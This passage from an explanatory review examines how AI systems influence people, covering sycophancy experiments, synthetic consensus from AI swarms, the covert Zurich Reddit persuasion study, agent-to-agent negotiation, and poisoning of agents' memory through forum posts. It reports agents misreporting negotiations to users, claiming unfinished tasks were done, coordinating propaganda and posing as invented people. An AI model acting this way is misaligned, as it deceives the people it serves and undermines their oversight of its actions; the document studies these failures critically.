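A measure of time spent would therefore count an angry reply as a success, even though a satisfaction rating might count it as a failure. De Freitas and colleagues suspect that companies build these tactics in. But a company could also end up with them without intending to, by keeping whichever version of a companion held users longest. The audit can't distinguish between these explanations, because both would produce the same farewell.

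### Flattering advice that moderated people's choices

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment in which sycophantic advice, on average, moved people away from the direction they already favoured. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% predicted that it would push people further in that direction.

The 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger, how much to invest in a fund or how much tax someone owed. They first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to decide without help, to talk to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or to talk to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

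The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's first leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann then compared the final choices of people who had leaned towards a higher answer with those of people who had leaned towards a lower one. They measured the difference in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely choices normally vary. Without a chatbot, the two groups ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot moved the first group down by 0.113 and the second up by 0.103, which narrowed the gap by about a fifth:

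`−0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216`

This is probably because 38% of the considerations still went against the participant's leaning, and participants were most likely to have overlooked these. Participants also became more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Extra flattery cancelled most of the benefit. With the more flattering chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the participant's leaning, and the gap was no longer significantly smaller than without any advice.

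Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models. All favoured the user's leaning, but sycophancy had not increased significantly since 2024. Participants rated the more flattering chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which suggests companies have little to gain from adding flattery. Ratings on Claude.ai showed a different pattern, perhaps because people there choose what to discuss and some come for reassurance. In the experiment, the researchers set the topics and assigned the flattery at random. Many of the tasks also paid a bonus for a good answer, so participants had a reason to prefer useful advice.

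The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that sycophantic advice usually makes people more extreme. The researchers used a varied set of decisions from an earlier study instead of choosing ones that suited their hypothesis. They accept that the result may not hold for questions closer to a person's identity. They cite a 2025 experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic AI were less willing to repair the relationship than those whose AI challenged them.

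The measure also can't detect an agent's own bias. If a chatbot pushed everyone towards plan B, whatever they first preferred, both groups would move the same way and the gap between them might not change. Anthropic's trial with the farming data measured that kind of influence and found a lot of it.

An average also gives little information about rare cases. The experiment included about 5,000 chats with the ordinary chatbot. At the rate found on Claude.ai, about four of them would have had severe potential for reality distortion. The actual number was probably lower, because a delusion is unlikely to develop in a three-minute chat about a savings account.

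## How groups of agents change what people think others believe

A single agent can influence Maria only through what it tells her, but a group of agents on her patients' forum can also influence her by how many of them agree. She may dismiss one member's report that plan B paid promptly for a new inhaler. If a dozen members report the same thing within a week, she will probably take it seriously, which would normally be reasonable.

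Agreement is good evidence only when people have reached their views separately. Suppose a forum member recommends plan B 60% of the time if it really is the better plan and 40% of the time if it isn't. Each recommendation is then 1.5 times as likely if B is better. If Maria starts undecided, five independent recommendations should make her fairly confident:

`1.5^5 ≈ 7.6, and 7.6 / (7.6 + 1) ≈ 88%`

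Now suppose that one operator runs all five accounts and would have praised plan B whether or not it was better. The posts are then equally likely either way, so Maria should stay at 50%. But she can't tell from the posts whether the accounts are independent. Synthetic consensus, the false appearance that many independent people agree, works by making her count one opinion five times.

### Why people follow a majority

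*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) summarises two reasons why people conform. They may assume that the majority is more likely to be right, or want to avoid the social consequences of standing apart. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants judged the lengths of lines after everyone else in the room had given the same wrong answer. On average, they agreed with the group in 37% of trials, although the right answer was obvious.

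Tsuchiya and Baba tested whether a panel of AI advisers has a similar effect. Their 348 participants predicted, for example, whether a person earned more than $50,000 or whether a defendant would reoffend. Each participant answered once, read advice from one, three or five AI systems that were each right 70% of the time, and then answered again. People decided more accurately with three advisers than with one, but five did not improve accuracy further. People relied too much on the advisers when they largely agreed, but a single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform.

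These participants knew that their advisers were AI systems. Tsuchiya and Baba cite an earlier study of social issues in which people did not treat agreement among several AI agents as a sign of reliability. If Maria recognises a crowd as software, it may influence her little more than one program would, so an operator has a reason to hide that the crowd is software.

People can also adopt a group's view while suspecting that some of its members are machines. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people and AI agents play a description game. In each of 40 rounds, the players were paired at random, described the same abstract shape, and saw their partner's description with a score for how similar the two descriptions were. The researchers varied the share of agents in the group.

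When agents made up 12.5% of a group, it agreed more strongly than a group of people alone, and largely on the people's wording. When they made up a third or a half, agreement fell by 23% and 15% respectively, because neither side fully adapted to the other. At 75%, the group again agreed strongly, but on the agents' wording. Groups led by people used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while groups led by agents used "triangle" and "square". Even when agents made up a third of the group, they contributed 61% of the words in its final vocabulary. People at first resisted wording from partners they took to be AI, but adopted it as it became the norm.

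Nobody had told these agents to promote triangles. They began with similar descriptions because they ran on the same model, and they changed their wording less than people did. Something close to synthetic consensus can therefore arise whenever many copies of one model join a discussion, even if no operator wants it. But the players had to match each other to do well and had no stake in what the shape was called, so people are likely to give up a political view less readily than a name for a shape.

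### From scripted bots to swarms

Fake crowds existed before language models. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) describes traditional bots as accounts that follow fixed instructions, such as always sharing one account's posts or replying with a prewritten message. Their repetition makes them fairly easy to find.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in the journal *Science* in January 2026, define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents with five properties:

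- Each agent keeps a lasting identity and a memory.
- The agents pursue shared objectives but vary their tone and content.
- They adapt in real time to how people respond.
- They need little human supervision.
- They can work on several platforms.

On Maria's forum, a scripted botnet might post "Plan B is the best!" from twenty new accounts. A swarm of AI agents could instead pose as a retired nurse, the father of an asthmatic child and a student who complains about everything. The agent posing as the nurse could ask about the son Maria mentioned in March. The random choice of tokens already varies the wording of each post, so this takes no extra effort.

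A swarm can also test its messages. Suppose the twenty personas each raise a different complaint about plan C, and a story about a refused inhaler draws the most replies. The next day, several personas can tell similar stories in different words. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to run millions of such comparisons and spread the winning version faster than any human team could. They also warn that swarms could harass people until they withdraw from public debate. Tsuchiya and Baba's finding about a single dissenter suggests that driving out the one member who defends plan C could matter more than adding a twenty-first supporter of plan B.

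Schroeder and colleagues present the harms to democracy as conditional, and list trends that could reduce them, such as a move to smaller communities and greater reliance on verified news outlets. UBC Science's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026), a university article about the paper, says that full-scale swarms "remain theoretical". It mentions deepfakes and fabricated news outlets in recent election campaigns as early signs, but these do not meet the definition of a swarm.

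### The mathematics of agents that never change their minds

Simple models of opinion help to explain how far a group of determined agents could move a population. In a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around them. Let 0 stand for the view that everyone holds at the start and 1 for the view that the agents promote. People give 95% of their weight to one another and 5% to the agents, which never change:

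`x(t+1) = 0.95 × x(t) + 0.05 × 1`

Here x(t) is the people's opinion after t rounds. In each round, they close 5% of the remaining distance to the agents' view, so 0.95^t of the original distance is left after t rounds. About half the distance is gone after 14 rounds (0.95^14 ≈ 0.49) and about 90% after 45. With a weight of 1%, it takes 69 rounds to cover half the distance, but people still end up at the agents' view.

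This is a startling result for such a small weight, and it should make us suspicious of the model. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's model, published in 1990, lets people keep some weight on their first opinion. If that weight is 20%, the equation becomes

`x(t+1) = 0.75 × x(t) + 0.20 × 0 + 0.05 × 1`

The opinion stops moving when x = 0.75x + 0.05, which gives x = 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.20. People move at most a fifth of the way towards the agents, however long the agents go on. In general, if w is the weight on the agents and a is the weight on the first opinion, the shift stops at w / (w + a). In the table, w is always 5%.

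| Weight on first opinion | Shift after 1 round | Shift after 14 rounds | Final shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 51% | 100% |
| 1% | 5% | 48% | 83% |
| 5% | 5% | 39% | 50% |
| 20% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 5% | 9% | 9% |

The agents' persistence matters, but it leads to total conversion only if people let go of their first opinion completely. The first round is the same in every row, so we can't learn which row describes real people from an experiment that measures only one conversation.

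A swarm could shift opinions further by increasing w, the weight people give to a propagandist's opinion. If people keep 20% weight on their first opinion and give 1% to a lone propagandist, they end up moving 0.01 / 0.21, or about 5%, of the way toward the propagandist's position. If they mistake the same propagandist for a crowd and give it 5% weight, they move 20% of the way. Equally stubborn opponents reduce this shift. With 5% weight on agents at each end of the scale and none on first opinions, people settle in the middle.

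The two models also predict different outcomes after the agents leave. If people are pulled towards their first opinion, they drift back to it; otherwise they keep the opinion they have. The model with this pull fits better with the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which the AI's effect on political attitudes faded, although that may be because people forgot the arguments.

Researchers at CISPA, a German centre for security research, applied Friedkin and Johnsen's model to networks of AI agents in which one agent persistently argues for a position. According to idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), they were surprised by how well it described changes in the other agents' opinions. People may hold on to their views more or less firmly than AI agents do, so the model may not describe them as well.

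Some evidence suggests that a few artificial participants can change how people behave. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) review two experiments in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*. In one, a small share of bots that acted partly at random helped people coordinate. In the other, participants who always cooperated kept more selfish people cooperating. In both, the people stood to gain from working together. Han and colleagues add that models of groups that mix people and artificial agents usually assume the agents act independently, which the members of a swarm do not.

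### A simulated campaign without people

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues studied whether agents can organise such a campaign by themselves. They simulated a social network modelled on X, with 50 AI agents as its users, all running on Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were operators instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles drawn from real Twitter accounts from the 2020 American election. Half of these 40 were sympathetic to the campaign and half were opposed.

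In each of 50 rounds, agents saw a feed of up to 100 posts and could write, share, comment or follow. The researchers compared three levels of coordination and ran each three times. At the first level, the operators knew only their goal. At the second, they also knew who their teammates were. At the third, they met every five rounds to review how their posts had performed, and each made three recommendations. A separate agent combined these into a ranked list of five strategies.

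| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' shares that went to teammates' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Operators' comments that went to teammates | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Density: possible links between operators that existed | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Clustering: how far operators formed closely linked groups | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Reciprocity: how far links ran both ways | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
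| Overlap in which posts operators shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Shares by ordinary agents per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

When the operators knew who their teammates were, their network was almost as tight as when they held regular strategy meetings. One operator explained that it wanted to share a post because several teammates had already engaged with it. Even without knowing their teammates, the ten operators, which all promoted the same hashtag, evidently found one another, as 82% of their shares went to teammates. If they had picked accounts at random, the figure would have been about 18%, since nine of the 49 other accounts were teammates.

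Orlando and colleagues conclude that coordination can emerge without explicit guidelines. But their appendix says the prompt for the second level added "explicit instructions for coordination" along with the teammates' names. Part of the jump between the first two columns may come from those instructions, and the study can't separate their effect from that of the names. Each level also had only three runs, and with ten operators the network had little room to become denser. Ballon reports that the team later got consistent results with 500 agents.

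The simulation included no humans. Language models played the ordinary users, and the main outcome was whether they used a hashtag, which Orlando and colleagues point out does not imply agreement. When the operators coordinated more, they got more shares from ordinary agents, but they did not get more comments or a more varied audience.

Language models may also respond to a majority differently from people. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models conformed in 13.3% of cases when the majority had no stated identity and in 16.7% when it belonged to their own group. The paper cites a 1990 experiment with people in which the corresponding rates were 32% and 58%. By that comparison, simulated audiences could be harder to sway than real ones, but they could also be easier to sway, since an agent has no friends, job or voting history to hold it to its assigned view. *A Quantitative Approach to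 Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models conform more as the reported majority grows to five but hardly more beyond that, and that how much they conform depends on which answer the majority gives.

The simulation does offer good evidence that software can now do the organising that once needed an office full of people. But a platform that compared accounts might well have noticed the operators, because their posts scored about 0.9 on a measure of similarity, against about 0.6 for ordinary agents, and they shared the same posts roughly three times as much.

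### Is collective belief programmable?

*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, a position paper by He, Shen and colleagues (May 2026), makes the bolder claim that coordinated agents allow someone to steer a population's beliefs deliberately and predictably. As evidence, the researchers simulated discussions among 200 "human-like" agents, which were again language models, with profiles based on the histories of Reddit users. They then added 80 agents that always argued against the majority and, after 50 rounds, compared the results with discussions that had no such agents.

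| Topic | View promoted by the added agents | Share holding it without them | Share holding it with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | Against | 2.0% | 35.2% |
| Brexit | In favour | 8.0% | 29.5% |
| Abortion | Against | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| Feminism | Against | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The same 80 agents gained 33 percentage points on one topic and half a point on another. The paper attributes this difference to the strength of the existing consensus, with a strong one resisting influence and a weak one giving way, but its figures don't support this. Without the added agents, 89% of the simulated users ended up in favour of capitalism and 80% in favour of feminism, so it was the larger majority that gave way. The paper itself calls the prediction of effects "unreliable", and an operator who can't tell in advance whether a campaign will move a third of the population or almost nobody is not programming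 it in any ordinary sense.

With 200 simulated people, 5 or 20 opposing agents had no detectable effect on the abortion topic, but 40 did. Yet in a separate test with 50 simulated people, a single agent whose posts everyone saw raised the share against abortion from 10.4% to 42.9%. If this carries over to real platforms, the number of accounts matters less than how many people see their posts, which depends heavily on the platform's ranking system.

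He and colleagues also removed the 80 agents partway through. When the agents left after round 10, almost all of the shift disappeared. When they left after round 30, a shift of 5.5 points remained. The researchers take this as a sign that beliefs can become self-sustaining. In terms of the two opinion models, whether the shift lasts depends on how strongly the simulated people return to their first view, and nobody has shown that they do so as strongly as real people would.

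### The secret experiment on Reddit

A team from the University of Zurich tested AI accounts on real people, without telling them, in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award its writer a symbol called a delta.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's own summary, reports that AI accounts replied to 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. For each post, the program wrote 16 possible replies, another model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and the account published it about 15 minutes later. A researcher reviewed every comment. The team randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the program. The generic version saw only the post. The personalised version also received a model's guesses of the author's age, gender, ethnicity,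 location and politics, based on up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The third version used a model trained on past replies that had earned deltas.

The personalised replies earned a delta in 18% of cases, the generic ones in 17% and the third version in 9%, compared with about 3% for human replies. The team reported that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people, and that no forum member had raised concerns that AI might have written the comments.

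The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* quotes their announcement, in which they rejected the excuse that nobody had done such a study before. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. iAfrica reports that the team falsely told the models in their instructions that users had given informed consent.

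The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and the researchers argued that the question was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The question is important, but that doesn't justify letting people who wanted an honest argument discuss sexual violence with an invented victim. Casey Fiesler, who studies research ethics at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Reddit considered legal action, and the university told 404 Media that it was investigating and that the results would not be published.

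Other researchers therefore have only a short summary, without peer review or data. The comparison with human replies is the study's weakest part. The team randomly assigned posts to different versions of the AI, but did not randomly assign whether a person or an AI replied. The human figure covers everyone who replied, including people who wrote one quick sentence, while the AI published the best of 16 drafts and skipped posts that required recent knowledge. In the team's favour, the personalised version also did better than 98% of the forum's experienced persuaders.

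The team also discarded 583 of the 1,061 posts because someone later deleted them. If the three groups were about equal in size, roughly 70 of the remaining 478 posts led to a delta. Counting every discarded post as a failure would lower the AI's overall rate from 15% to about 7%, which is still more than twice the human rate. The Decoder reports different totals, 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, and the summary does not explain the difference.

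The comparison among the AI versions is more reliable because they were assigned at random. Using personal details instead of generic replies changed the result by only about two posts, far too few to distinguish from luck.

The remaining findings are fairly modest. AI accounts took part in a large forum for four months, apparently without anyone complaining that they were AI, and dozens of people said these accounts had changed their minds. That is good evidence that the source of an argument can stay hidden. The experiment provides little evidence about synthetic consensus, because it tested individual replies and did not try to make it look as though a crowd agreed. It also took place on a forum where people ask others to change their minds and thank them for doing so, which is not how most people approach politics.

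### Do fake crowds change opinions outside the laboratory?

The main counter-evidence comes from 2016, before these models existed, when Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts aimed at American voters. Schroeder and colleagues cite research that found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and report that 1% of users saw 70% of the content. By those figures, the average user in that 1% saw about 230 times as much as the average user outside it. Most people gave the accounts no weight because they rarely saw them.

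Schroeder and colleagues reply that human operators could not write, test and adapt quickly enough, and that AI removes these limits. They add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, which measures of opinion may not capture. The first point is only partly convincing, because AI makes posts much easier to write, but the 2016 campaign seems to have lacked an audience more than text. A swarm would have to gain followers in communities that don't already agree with it. Agents that remember people and talk like locals may be better at this, but that is still a prediction.

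However, studies that found no detectable effect may still have missed a small one. A shift of a few tenths of a percentage point could decide a close election yet be too small for a survey to detect. A null result on opinion also doesn't show whether people came to misjudge what others think. After reading the forum, Maria may still prefer plan C but stop recommending it to newcomers because she concludes that everyone else has chosen B. The newcomers then see one fewer dissenting voice. None of these studies measured that effect in real people.

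Swarms could also do damage without persuading anyone. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a co-author of the *Science* paper, told UBC Science that people will probably trust unknown voices on social media less. That would protect them from fake accounts, but it would also make it harder for real people who aren't well known to be heard, and give an advantage to those who are already famous. The proposed remedies, such as observatories that track coordinated accounts and checks that a user is a person, are partly meant to preserve trust in unknown voices.

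The evidence gives more reason to worry about small groups than about national electorates. In the simulation by He and colleagues, the effect on the abortion topic appeared when the added agents made up about a sixth of all participants. Reaching that share would take five accounts on a patients' forum with 25 regular members, and 20 million on a platform with 100 million active users, though fewer could be enough on the platform if its ranking system gave them far more than their share of attention.

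## Influence that reaches people through their own agents

Maria could stop reading the patients' forum and still be influenced by it, because her assistant may read it for her. If several fake members complain about plan C, the assistant may save the complaint in its notes and advise her against plan C weeks later. She never sees the posts, only hears the claim from an assistant she chose, and she probably trusts it more than a stranger on a forum.

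This influence happens in two stages. First, other agents or their posts change something about Maria's agent, such as what it has stored or what price it accepts. Her agent then passes the result to her, either as advice or as a finished deal. Advice affects her only if she acts on it, while a finished deal affects her even if her opinions don't change.

### A marketplace where only agents haggle

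*Project Deal* (2026) provides the best evidence on finished deals, from a small market that Anthropic ran among its own staff. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Anthropic used the answers to write a system prompt for each person's agent and gave everyone a budget of $100. For a week, the agents posted listings, made offers and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without consulting their owners. Afterwards, people brought in the goods and swapped them.

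Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants did not know this. They also didn't know until after a survey which version's deals they would carry out by exchanging the goods. It was one of the all-Opus versions, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

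In the mixed versions, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku (p = 0.001). Opus also got better prices. On the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed version and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. One buyer's agent paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

Anthropic estimated from all 782 deals in the four versions that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and that an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was about a fifth of the $12 median price. Together, the two estimates give the expected price for each pairing, relative to a deal between two Opus agents.

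| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Difference in price |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | Opus | $0 |
| Opus | Haiku | +$2.45 |
| Haiku | Opus | −$2.68 |
| Haiku | Haiku | −$0.23 |

The last row suggests that a weak agent costs its owner money mainly when the other side has a stronger one. If everybody used Haiku, prices would hardly change.

Models were assigned to people at random, but the deals were not random, and Anthropic notes that the estimates may be too high if Opus agents also found better opportunities. The general result is still plausible because it resembles that of *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), in which agents negotiated over real consumer products without real owners. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that the agents in that study differed widely in negotiating skill.

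### Did people notice the worse terms?

In the survey, participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06. Satisfaction with the deals was 0.217 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.378). Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher.

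Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. They had a better chance of noticing it than most customers would, because the survey showed them their results from all four versions, while someone with one agent and one finished deal has nothing to compare it with.

The ratings are also consistent with people noticing and not minding much. Participants ranked whole bundles of goods, and getting a book they wanted may have mattered more to them than saving $3. The survey was also small. With a p-value of 0.378, the true difference in satisfaction could be anywhere from about −0.3 to +0.7 points, so people with Haiku may have been moderately less satisfied. The fairness averages could also hide unfair deals. If 1 meant unfair to the seller and 7 unfair to the buyer, the ratings of underpaid sellers and overcharged buyers would cancel out.

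The participants were volunteers from an AI company who traded with colleagues, and 52 of the 69 finished the survey. Only Opus agents made the real trades, so none of the participants lost money because of Haiku. An Opus agent sold one participant's lab-grown ruby for $65 and a Haiku agent sold it for $35, but the $35 sale was only simulated. Someone who had really handed over the ruby for $35 might have looked at the deal more closely.

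### How much the owner's instructions matter

In Project Deal, the choice of model mattered more than how people had told their agents to bargain. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining did not pay less. Sellers who asked for it got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had set.

Alex Imas of the University of Chicago and two colleagues, Lee and Misra, found almost the opposite in *Agentic Interactions* (2026). They asked each participant to write instructions for two agents, one selling a used Toyota and one buying it. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so the agents were bargaining over how to divide $4,000. Participants could test their instructions as often as they liked, and earned a larger bonus the more of the $4,000 their agents won. In a separate task, people negotiated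 over the same car directly with one another.

All the participants had the same goal and the same facts, but the prices their agents agreed on varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves. Some of this variation was random, but when the researchers paired the agents with different opponents, the results also depended systematically on who had written the instructions.

According to Imas and colleagues, the owners' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation in results, and the text of their instructions to the agents explained about 63%. The agents had no information about their owners' gender or personality, yet both helped to predict the results, sometimes in the opposite direction from that seen in negotiations between people. The 63% figure may be too high because it comes from converting each text into a long list of numbers, which can match past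 results partly by accident.

The researchers call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency". People who lack it may get worse deals and blame the market, because they never see what the same agent would have achieved with better instructions.

Anthropic acknowledges that its result is "somewhat in tension" with this study, in which better models made little difference. One possible reason is that Claude interviewed Anthropic's participants before the company wrote their agents' prompts, which may have evened out differences in skill. Imas's participants had to write a complete strategy themselves. If so, an assistant that interviews Maria thoroughly could protect her from her own vague instructions, but she would still be at a disadvantage if the insurer had a stronger model.

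### When the agent misreports to its owner

Project Deal's agents never checked with their owners, and one bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. Anthropic says it doesn't recommend using agents this way. Consulting the owner should prevent some mistakes, but the owner then depends on the agent's account of the negotiation.

*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 11,200 simulated negotiations with eight models. In half of the negotiations, one of the two agents could talk privately to a user, played by another language model. This user had to approve the final deal but couldn't see the messages between the agents. Agents with a user got 13.7% more out of the negotiation on average.

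In 14.3% of the negotiations with a user, however, the agent misled or pressured that user. Most often, it misreported what had happened in the negotiation or left out an important alternative. One agent urged its user to accept a deal, claiming that the seller would not lower the price, although the seller had never said so. Another told its user it would make a counteroffer, but accepted the other side's proposal and then blamed "the system".

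GPT-5.6 Terra misled or pressured its user in 1.6% of negotiations, while Claude Haiku 4.5, the weaker model in Project Deal, did so in 50%. Without Haiku, the average would be about 9%. These failures were almost unrelated to how good a deal the agent got, so Pan and colleagues regard them as malfunctions rather than a bargaining tactic. A user therefore could not detect them by checking whether the agent usually gets good prices.

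Pan and colleagues argue that a user's presence changes how agents behave. The 14.3% is weak evidence for this, because an agent without a user has nobody to mislead. The rate of false or otherwise improper statements to the other side is a better comparison, and it rose from 2.6% without a user to 5.5% with one. We also can't tell from the study whether real people would have believed the false reports. But if Maria's assistant tells her that insurer C refuses to lower its price, she can check this only by reading the negotiation or contacting the insurer herself.

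### What an agent picks up in the background

An agent can also expose its owner to influence from material the owner never asked it to read. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal agent with a lasting memory. The agent checks sources such as email, news and forums at regular intervals, and by default it tells its owner only about things that need attention. In the January 2026 version the researchers tested, whatever the agent read during these checks entered the same working memory as its conversations with its owner.

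The researchers built a private copy of Moltbook, a discussion site like Reddit whose members are AI agents. They gave five agents different personalities, ran them all on Claude Haiku 4.5, and exposed them to posts with false claims about software, investments and academic papers. The posts contained no hidden commands, so this was not prompt injection. The researchers then gave each agent a task for which the false claim mattered.

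Apparent consensus influenced the agents most. A claim had much less effect if even one commenter expressed doubt, including when the post came from one of the forum's moderators. Tsuchiya and Baba saw a similar effect in people. Personality mattered too. When all the signals supported a claim, it misled the agent configured to be bold in 61% of cases and the sceptical one in 17%. Access to web search did not reliably help, because the agents sometimes didn't use it or trusted the posts anyway.

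Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a false claim could carry over into a new conversation. The table gives their highest rates, which came from tests where the user had explicitly asked the agent to review the session and save useful findings.

| Result | Agent read only the false post | False post was one of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent saved the claim | 91% | 29% |
| Claim misled a later answer | 76% | 18% |
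| Claim misled a later answer, with web search available | 42% | 11% |

The right-hand column is closer to normal use. With five agents and nine scenarios, each figure apparently comes from 45 runs, so 18% is only eight runs. When the user didn't ask the agent to save anything, no false claims carried over.

A saved claim is harder for the owner to question than one the agent has just looked up. If Maria asks her assistant to search for complaints about plan C, it will probably show her where it found them. Once it has saved a complaint without the source, it may present the complaint as its own knowledge. The researchers call this "source laundering". Maria knows her assistant is an AI system, but she doesn't know that other AI accounts contributed to its answer.

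These results come from one family of models and an artificial forum. OpenClaw's developers have since changed the program so that it removes some background activity from the conversation record. Zhang and colleagues argue that this doesn't solve the wider problem, because the agent can still process outside material and its owner's requests together.

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a less controlled setting in which twenty researchers tried for two weeks in February 2026 to make OpenClaw agents fail. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, picked up unsafe practices from other agents, or reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. The researchers had not followed OpenClaw's security advice, and their case studies show that these failures can happen but don't measure how often.

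Influencing an agent doesn't require false claims. In *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, Cherep and Singh tested how default options, suggestions and highlighted information affect models that choose on a user's behalf. An insurer could therefore design its website to influence Maria's assistant instead of Maria. Anthropic warns that companies may start competing for agents' attention, which might not benefit the people those agents represent.

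### What agents write about humans on Moltbook

The real Moltbook opened in late January 2026 and had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks, according to Shapira and colleagues. *How Agents Represent Humans* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026) analysed an archive of the site from April, with about 1.1 million posts and as many comments. Only 103,408 agents wrote these posts and comments, about 4% of the number registered earlier. Unless the archive is very incomplete, most registered agents never wrote anything.

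The researchers searched the posts for general claims about humans and had GPT-5.1 classify them. They found 5,248 statements that judged humans' competence, independence, friendliness or morality. Of these, 73% were negative and more than two thirds concerned competence. Agents often described humans as slow, unreliable or limited in their thinking. Over time, the share of negative statements stayed between about 40% and 46%, presumably lower than 73% because the total also includes neutral descriptions of human habits and feelings.

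Such judgements are rare on the site as a whole. The search found them in at most about one post in 200, though it missed some because it left out sentences that referred only to "people", a word that agents on Moltbook often use for one another. Owners can also tell their agents what to post, so the statements may not reflect what the agents would write without instructions.

Xu and colleagues warn that repeated claims about human incompetence could harm people who read them. They cite experiments in which women did worse on difficult mathematics tests when researchers made gender differences relevant. The comparison is rather distant, because those women encountered the stereotype in connection with a test they were about to take, while the usual readers of Moltbook are agents. Xu and colleagues did not measure effects on human readers.

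They also worry that agents may come to treat human judgement as a weak safeguard. If Maria's assistant adopted that view, it might consult her less often before signing a contract. Zhang and colleagues' experiment makes this conceivable, but the agents in it absorbed specific factual claims, such as which software version to install. Nobody has shown that an agent becomes less willing to consult its owner after reading unflattering posts about humans.

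### From the agent's answer to the owner's beliefs

None of these studies followed an influence from a post, through someone's agent, to a lasting change in that person's beliefs. There is evidence for each part of the route. False posts changed some agents' later answers, and in Anthropic's trial with the farming data, participants chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time. Multiplying this by the 18% from the more realistic memory test suggests that a false post could determine the choices of about 15% of owners whose agents read it:

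`0.18 × 0.86 ≈ 0.15`

This is probably far too high for everyday life. The 18% comes from a small model whose user had asked it to save what it had learned, and the 86% comes from choices between two defensible options. People may be more likely to reject a false claim, particularly about a subject they know well. Even those who act on the claim may not believe it for long, since the attitude changes measured by Hackenburg and colleagues mostly faded.

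But an agent's memory could make the effect last longer. Maria might forget a complaint about plan C within a month, but her assistant could repeat it every time she asks about insurance. In the opinion models of DeGroot and of Friedkin and Johnsen, her assistant would then be the participant whose opinion never changes. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to study real owners for months and ask about their views when the assistant isn't there to remind them.

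When a person's agent makes a bad deal, the person loses the same amount whatever they believe about it. For example, if Maria lets her assistant sign contracts and a stronger agent talks it into paying five euros a month too much for a plan, she loses 60 euros a year.

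## How hidden influence can be detected

If Maria's assistant agrees to pay five euros a month too much, her bank statement will show what she paid but not what a better negotiator would have got. Similarly, when it gives her advice, she can judge whether the argument for plan B is sound, but she can't tell whether the assistant changed her choice unless she knows what she would have chosen without it.

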